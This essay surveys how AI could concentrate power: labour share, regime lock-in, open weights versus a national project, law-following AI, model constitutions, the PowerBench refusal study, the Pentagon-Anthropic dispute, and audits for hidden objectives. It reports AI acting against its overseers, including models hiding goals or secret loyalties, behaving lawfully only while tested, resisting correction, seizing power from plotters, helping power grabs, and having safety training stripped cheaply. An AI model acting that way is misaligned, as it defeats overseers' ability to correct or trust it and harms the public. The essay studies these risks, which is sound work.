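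Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on institutions, worries more about what mass unemployment would do to citizens. He thinks shared prosperity held liberal democracy together. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that Acemoglu does not believe liberal democracy could survive if half the population or more became jobless and felt dispensable. In this account, democracy fails because people can no longer settle their differences, whether or not the government still needs them. Acemoglu wants limits on the dominance of big technology companies, and he wants AI that makes workers more useful, but in August 2026 he still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

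Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects new technology to bring better jobs, as it has before. Angelo (2026) presents Thierer's view alongside Acemoglu's in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail' warns…*. The historical record supports Thierer, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, whereas AI might eventually do the rest too.

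The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the important concentration of power has already happened. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that the spread of AI products gives companies power "that goes far beyond their deep pockets", and that other people use AI on us as well as for us. The institute adds that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are reshaping markets, institutions and infrastructure that public life depends on. This usefully corrects arguments that begin with superintelligence. Still, courts can fine these companies, legislators can break them up and their engineers can resign, so their power falls well short of the entrenchment that Stead and Hobbs require for extreme power concentration.

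Workers' share of income is the obvious number to watch. In December 2026, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income (everything the economy pays out, including wages, profits and rents) in the third quarter. It also reported that 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

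The share of income that goes to wages does not isolate the effect of AI. It had been declining gradually for decades before anyone used a chatbot at work, and economists have blamed foreign trade, weaker unions and dominant firms, among other things. AI can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because the enormous profits of chip makers add to total income. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour is a different measure, so the share has not suddenly dropped from that level. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not.

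### How earlier regimes ended

Expert surveys give little evidence about whether a loss of power would last. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from centralised power above 10% by 2030, even with practical safeguards. But "catastrophic" covered both authoritarian lock-in and a financial loss of $100 billion, which would be far easier to recover from.

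The theoretical case for permanence is more developed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill makes related arguments in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), though he is not very confident that the necessary technologies will arrive soon. To make a regime permanent, AI would have to block all the ways past regimes have ended.

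A dictatorship can end when the ruler dies and his heir wants something different. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him in Spain, who then helped to dismantle the dictatorship. An AI system trained on a ruler's values could take the place of a human heir and stay in office, with backup copies used to correct any errors that crept in. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. He also considers rulers who live indefinitely because medicine stops ageing or because they are digital.

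A democracy might build a mass surveillance system for a good reason and leave it to a successor who used it to prevent revolt. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a future invention made it easy for a small group to devastate civilisation. Survival might then require watching everyone all the time. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom warns that such a system could also help a despot.

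Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 when the Romanian army changed sides. Machine soldiers and officials would not change sides if they reliably did what their ruler wanted. This applies Davidson's argument about cooperation over a longer period. The ruler would still have to do without human engineers or find a way to trust them.

Outside rivals can bring down a regime, as Vietnam's army did when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Domestic surveillance would not have prevented that. Removing this threat takes something like a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government strong enough to prevent war, but a tyrannical one would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. AI could produce a singleton if one country gained an overwhelming lead, or if the leading powers agreed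 to set up a joint institution and defend it. MacAskill adds that several powers could coexist permanently if defence became much easier than attack, especially once they had settled different star systems.

Changing ideas can weaken a regime. By the late 1980s, many Soviet officials no longer believed in the system enough to defend it. MacAskill suggests that future rulers could choose the values of the AI systems that make up most of the population, and perhaps those of their own descendants. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never lose a belief. Once there was little left to invent, new technology would no longer upset the established order either.

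Gradual disempowerment would leave people permanently unable to influence how their culture changes. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change faster once machines produce it, so no one's values would stay fixed. A ruler trying to preserve one doctrine forever, by contrast, would have to prevent that drift.

### Why it might not last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be possible, and much would have to go right for the ruler to achieve it. AI systems would have to keep the same goals through every repair and upgrade, and the ruler would need a way to check that they had. Misaligned AI could remove a dictator from power as well as deprive the rest of humanity of its future.

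It is also hard to write goals that will stay clear in circumstances nobody foresaw. MacAskill's ghosts illustrate the difficulty, since Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the constitution allowed a national bank. Rulers who knew they might be mistaken could leave themselves or their successors some freedom to change course. Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that a regime can tolerate some vagueness if it has a reliable way of settling disputes and outsiders cannot exploit them.

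Opponents would also have time to act before they lost every means of resisting. Jedlička's point about resistance is strongest here, because a government that has automated its tax base but not its army can still face a mutiny. Davidson thinks people could deal with gradual losses as they appear, with AI's help, whereas a coup might leave no time. That seems right as long as those who notice the problem still have enough influence to fix it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would.

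A regime would need a very low risk of collapse to last for many centuries. With a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would need to cut the annual risk from all causes to about 0.07%. Real risks are not constant, and the argument for lock-in is that AI would push them towards zero as rivals disappeared and the technology improved. No government has come close to zero risk. But a regime could do most of the harm that people fear in much less than a thousand years, and even at 1% a year it would have a better than one-in-three chance of outlasting nearly everyone who remembered the time before it.

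## Should AI be spread widely, held in one project or made to obey the law?

If AI could make a regime impossible to remove, any remedy would have to come before that regime took power. The three main proposals are for developers to publish their models for anyone to run, for a government to supervise a single national project, or for engineers to build AI that refuses illegal orders. Each guards against a different danger but makes another one worse.

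| Remedy | What it could prevent | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread AI widely | Exclusive access by a few executives or officials | Terrorists and criminals getting the same capabilities |
| Hold AI in one supervised project | Reckless competition, foreign theft, a company too strong for its government | Whoever controls the project having no rival |
| Make AI obey the law | Machine soldiers and officials carrying out a coup on command | Whoever makes or interprets the law controlling every machine |

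### Spreading AI widely

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, has long argued that democracy needs such models. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so he wants many different assistants for the same reason a country needs many newspapers. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He also gave a commercial reason, which was that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's technology.

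Meta has since become more cautious. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Spreading AI widely in this way relies on companies giving away expensive models, which they may stop doing when their interests change.

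The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that safety rules would concentrate power. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), its co-founder Marc Andreessen compares the campaign for AI regulation to the one for Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported. His bootleggers are AI executives who ask for licences that would protect them from start-ups and open models. The charge is plausible, although the firm invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in the outcome. Whether a rule would favour incumbents depends largely on its design. Requiring a licence to train any large model would favour companies that can afford lawyers, but requiring the few biggest developers to admit auditors would burden only the incumbents.

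Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up some technologies more than others. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he favours inventions that make protection easier than attack without putting anyone in charge, such as better air filtration against pandemics and software that is harder to hack. In nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years than let a single group monopolise it. The result shows that people can fear both AI and those who own it, although his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

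Buterin later suggested an emergency shutoff that would be difficult to abuse. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover all such chips or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines while keeping their own running.

Open models don't give everyone equal power, because running them takes chips. Suppose a company can run ten million copies of a model and a newspaper can run ten. Publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the company still has a million times as much AI labour. Defensive technology would help the newspaper only if defending took far less AI labour than attacking.

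Open models' lag also matters more as progress speeds up. If some measure of capability doubles every eight months and open models are eight months behind, the best closed model is twice as capable by that measure. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would mean a 256-fold gap. Open models would therefore offer the least protection during the sudden acceleration that most worries Forethought's researchers.

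The usual objection to open weights is that people could misuse the models. A developer cannot recall a published model or monitor how people use it, and its safety training is easy to undo. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. That does little harm if the model can only write offensive essays, but it would matter a great deal if the model could design a pathogen.

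*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share each capability as widely as is safe. Most people could use AI for political strategy. Hacking ability would go first to people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Anything too dangerous to publish would still go to auditors and to representatives of more than one branch of government. This seems better than giving a capability to only one user or to everyone, since a few dozen people who distrust one another could obstruct a plot, and terrorists would not get access. But capabilities are hard to separate, because a model that can find software flaws for someone repairing them can also find them for an attacker.

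### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with defence firms. He thought that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would let the United States slow down for some months at the most dangerous stage to work on safety. He trusted the constitution, the courts and the military chain of command more than he trusted a chief executive with superintelligence.

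Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes how much of this a merger would achieve. A merger would stop American companies racing one another, but regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's safety. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Pooling chips would speed up American work, but bureaucracy would slow it. A single project could have better security but would also be a more tempting target.

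It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work closely with the president. Forethought therefore concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, though its researchers are very uncertain.

Forethought's conclusion depends on how much a single project would reduce the risk of misalignment. More projects mean more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. If each of five had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Companies that use similar methods would tend to fail together, so the real increase would be smaller. Someone who fears misalignment much more than dictatorship might still accept a single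 project. Forethought answers that faster racing with China could cancel the benefit.

If a government does centralise AI, *AI-Enabled Coups* advises it to make the project coup-proof. A public-private partnership would be safer than full nationalisation, and several organisations should be able to sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, preferably along with allied countries. No individual should have too much authority, and separate human teams should control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. In the Prometheus story, these rules would have made it much harder for Reeves to replace his researchers and corrupt the next generation of systems on his own.

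The rules might not last. Forethought's researchers point out that a government can abandon checks and balances it has written for itself, whereas competing companies stay separate without anyone having to enforce a promise. The researchers haven't seen a convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its overseers once it was immensely powerful.

An international project would at least put some of the overseers outside one president's control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which its researchers describe as work in progress, considers designs for such a project. One, named after Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964, treats AGI as shared commercial infrastructure. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de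 facto world government. Its voting rules would then matter even to people in countries that had never joined.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Neither of these proposals limits what the AI will do for its owner. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so would benefit their boss.

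One example in *Law-Following AI* is set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hackers to kill her opponent, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. Human hackers might have refused, if only for fear of prison. AI hackers have no such fear, and legal immunities make it difficult for victims to sue a government afterwards. The paper therefore proposes testing AI agents before they get sensitive government jobs. Congress could also declare official acts by untested agents void.

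The article argues for law over a developer's own values because elected legislatures make laws and courts have procedures for settling disputes about them. It doesn't require an agent to obey every statute perfectly. It gives the most weight to constitutional and criminal law, and it would sometimes let an agent take a legal risk. Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge discussed why even people who approve of a law often resent its perfect enforcement (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises the technical concern that an agent might obey the law during tests and break it once oversight weakens.

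A larger limitation is that leaders can change the law. Law-following AI would obstruct a coup, which is illegal by definition, but it might assist democratic backsliding if a loyal legislature had authorised every step. In an autocracy, it could become an efficient tool of repression. It would not prevent citizens from losing their bargaining power while everyone obeys the law.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models require more than obeying the law. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a power grab has always needed, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". To judge legitimacy,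 Claude should consider whether someone gains power fairly, remains accountable and acts openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude from helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society.

Under these rules, an AI could refuse to help with a power grab that is lawful but dishonest, which a strictly law-following system would assist. But the rules also let a company decide what counts as legitimate, and a writer in Lawfare asks where Anthropic gets the authority to issue a constitution at all. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company has other models for specialised uses that may not fully fit the constitution, which could be a serious gap if armies use them.

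OpenAI leaves its models less room for such judgements. Its *Model Spec* (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Most rules at the highest level are prohibitions that neither customers nor OpenAI's own system messages can override. But *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality for everyone.

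### When authorities disagree about the law

Suppose a president orders robot troops to seize ballots on election night. The attorney general declares the order lawful, but a federal judge forbids it. A robot that simply accepted the president's interpretation of the law would in effect be loyal to the president alone, even with a legal opinion supporting the order. But presidents do have authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require machines to disregard a president's interpretation.

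The robot could instead rely on its own reading of the law, but if that reading were eccentric, every copy might act on it at once. Alternatively, it could predict what the courts would eventually decide, which would tie its behaviour to a human authority. But the prediction would have to exclude the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon, and some disputes about presidential power never reach a court. If the robots obeyed any judge immediately, one district judge could redirect an entire army. The article suggests giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

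AI systems could also refuse to act, which helps whichever side needs them less. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Inaction would work well on election night, because the president needs the robots to do something, but badly if a general had already surrounded parliament with loyal human troops and only the robots could stop them.

It would be safer not to make a robot army the final judge in a constitutional crisis. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, perhaps with a judicial veto. These checks would stop most illegal orders before any machine had to interpret the constitution.

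### What current models refuse

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to 576 requests for help with changing who has power. Some requests would empower the user without weakening anyone else, and others would only weaken someone else. In a power-grabbing request, the user gains power by taking it from another person or group.

The models refused 3.1% of requests for self-empowerment, 14.5% of those that would only weaken someone and 23.6% of power grabs. They refused 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. They also refused 20.3% of a separate set of requests that shifted no power but that cautious models might decline anyway. That rate did not rise detectably with the size of the group affected, which suggests that the models were responding to the loss of power and not just to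 the scale of the request. The average refusal rate for power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35% across models, so a plotter could choose one that refuses less often.

These results don't show that AI would assist three coups in four. None of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful means, and many concerned ordinary ambitions at work or in business, where help may be appropriate. Each test was a single text message, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. A persistent user might get more help, and reasoning made models refuse less on average in a preliminary test of eight models. No test had an agent carry out a plan over several weeks, as a usurper would need.

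### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even good rules for a model protect people only if powerful customers accept them. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

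On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

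An elected government has reason to worry about a private veto over its army, and a company that can change how military AI behaves could also give that AI a secret loyalty. But removing the developer's limits leaves fewer people who can refuse the government's own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends contracts that let both sides block especially dangerous uses. The dispute shows how hard such contracts would be to negotiate when the customer can punish a supplier for asking for them. Courts or legislators could impose limits that neither side could drop, so the limits would not depend on a company's willingness to lose a customer.

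### The conflict with preventing AI takeover

If misalignment were solved, AI would also reliably obey someone trying to seize power. Making AI refuse some orders reduces that danger but gives the AI some independence, which a misaligned system could use to resist correction.

Under Anthropic's compromise, Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or try to avoid being shut down. Anthropic ranks safety above Claude's ethical judgement because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail. This seems sensible while nobody can verify those values. But it also means that a usurper who controlled the company could retrain a model that refused to help, so other people would still have to control access to the training process.

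Restricting access creates a similar conflict. It reduces the chances that a dangerous model will escape or that a terrorist will misuse it, but it gives the few people who still have access an advantage over everyone else. Some security measures avoid this by also applying to the people in charge. If even the chief executive needed several people's permission to use an unrestricted model, and independent reviewers checked the logs, the model would be harder to steal and to abuse.

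The conflict is sharpest in the idea of a "pivotal act", a single step, taken with the help of powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risk of AI takeover. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave destroying all the world's graphics chips as an illustration, not a plan. The argument is that if a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, one careful laboratory is not enough, because a careless one may build such a system months later.

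The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act is harmful. Rivals who learned that a laboratory intended to shut them down by force would race harder and cooperate less. He would rather have developers demonstrate the danger and leave governments and other institutions to enforce limits. To outsiders, a laboratory preparing a pivotal act would look much like one preparing a coup, and they could not verify its good intentions. Critch's alternative is slower, which is a serious drawback if MIRI is right that there would be little time. MIRI itself now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

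The two dangers also have a common cause. A usurper who replaces soldiers and officials with AI removes the people who might notice that the AI has goals of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a coup that relied on misaligned systems might succeed only until those systems took power for themselves. Even a selfish plotter therefore has a reason to want reliable tests for hidden goals, and those tests could also reveal an AI's secret loyalty to the plotter.

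Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried such tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed, which fits Lamerton and Roger's later finding that audits from outside miss narrow secret loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that independent auditors see a model's internals and training data, and ideally the code and its full change history. A single national project would make auditing harder, because the auditors might have no AI of comparable ability except the project's own, which could share the loyalty they were looking for.
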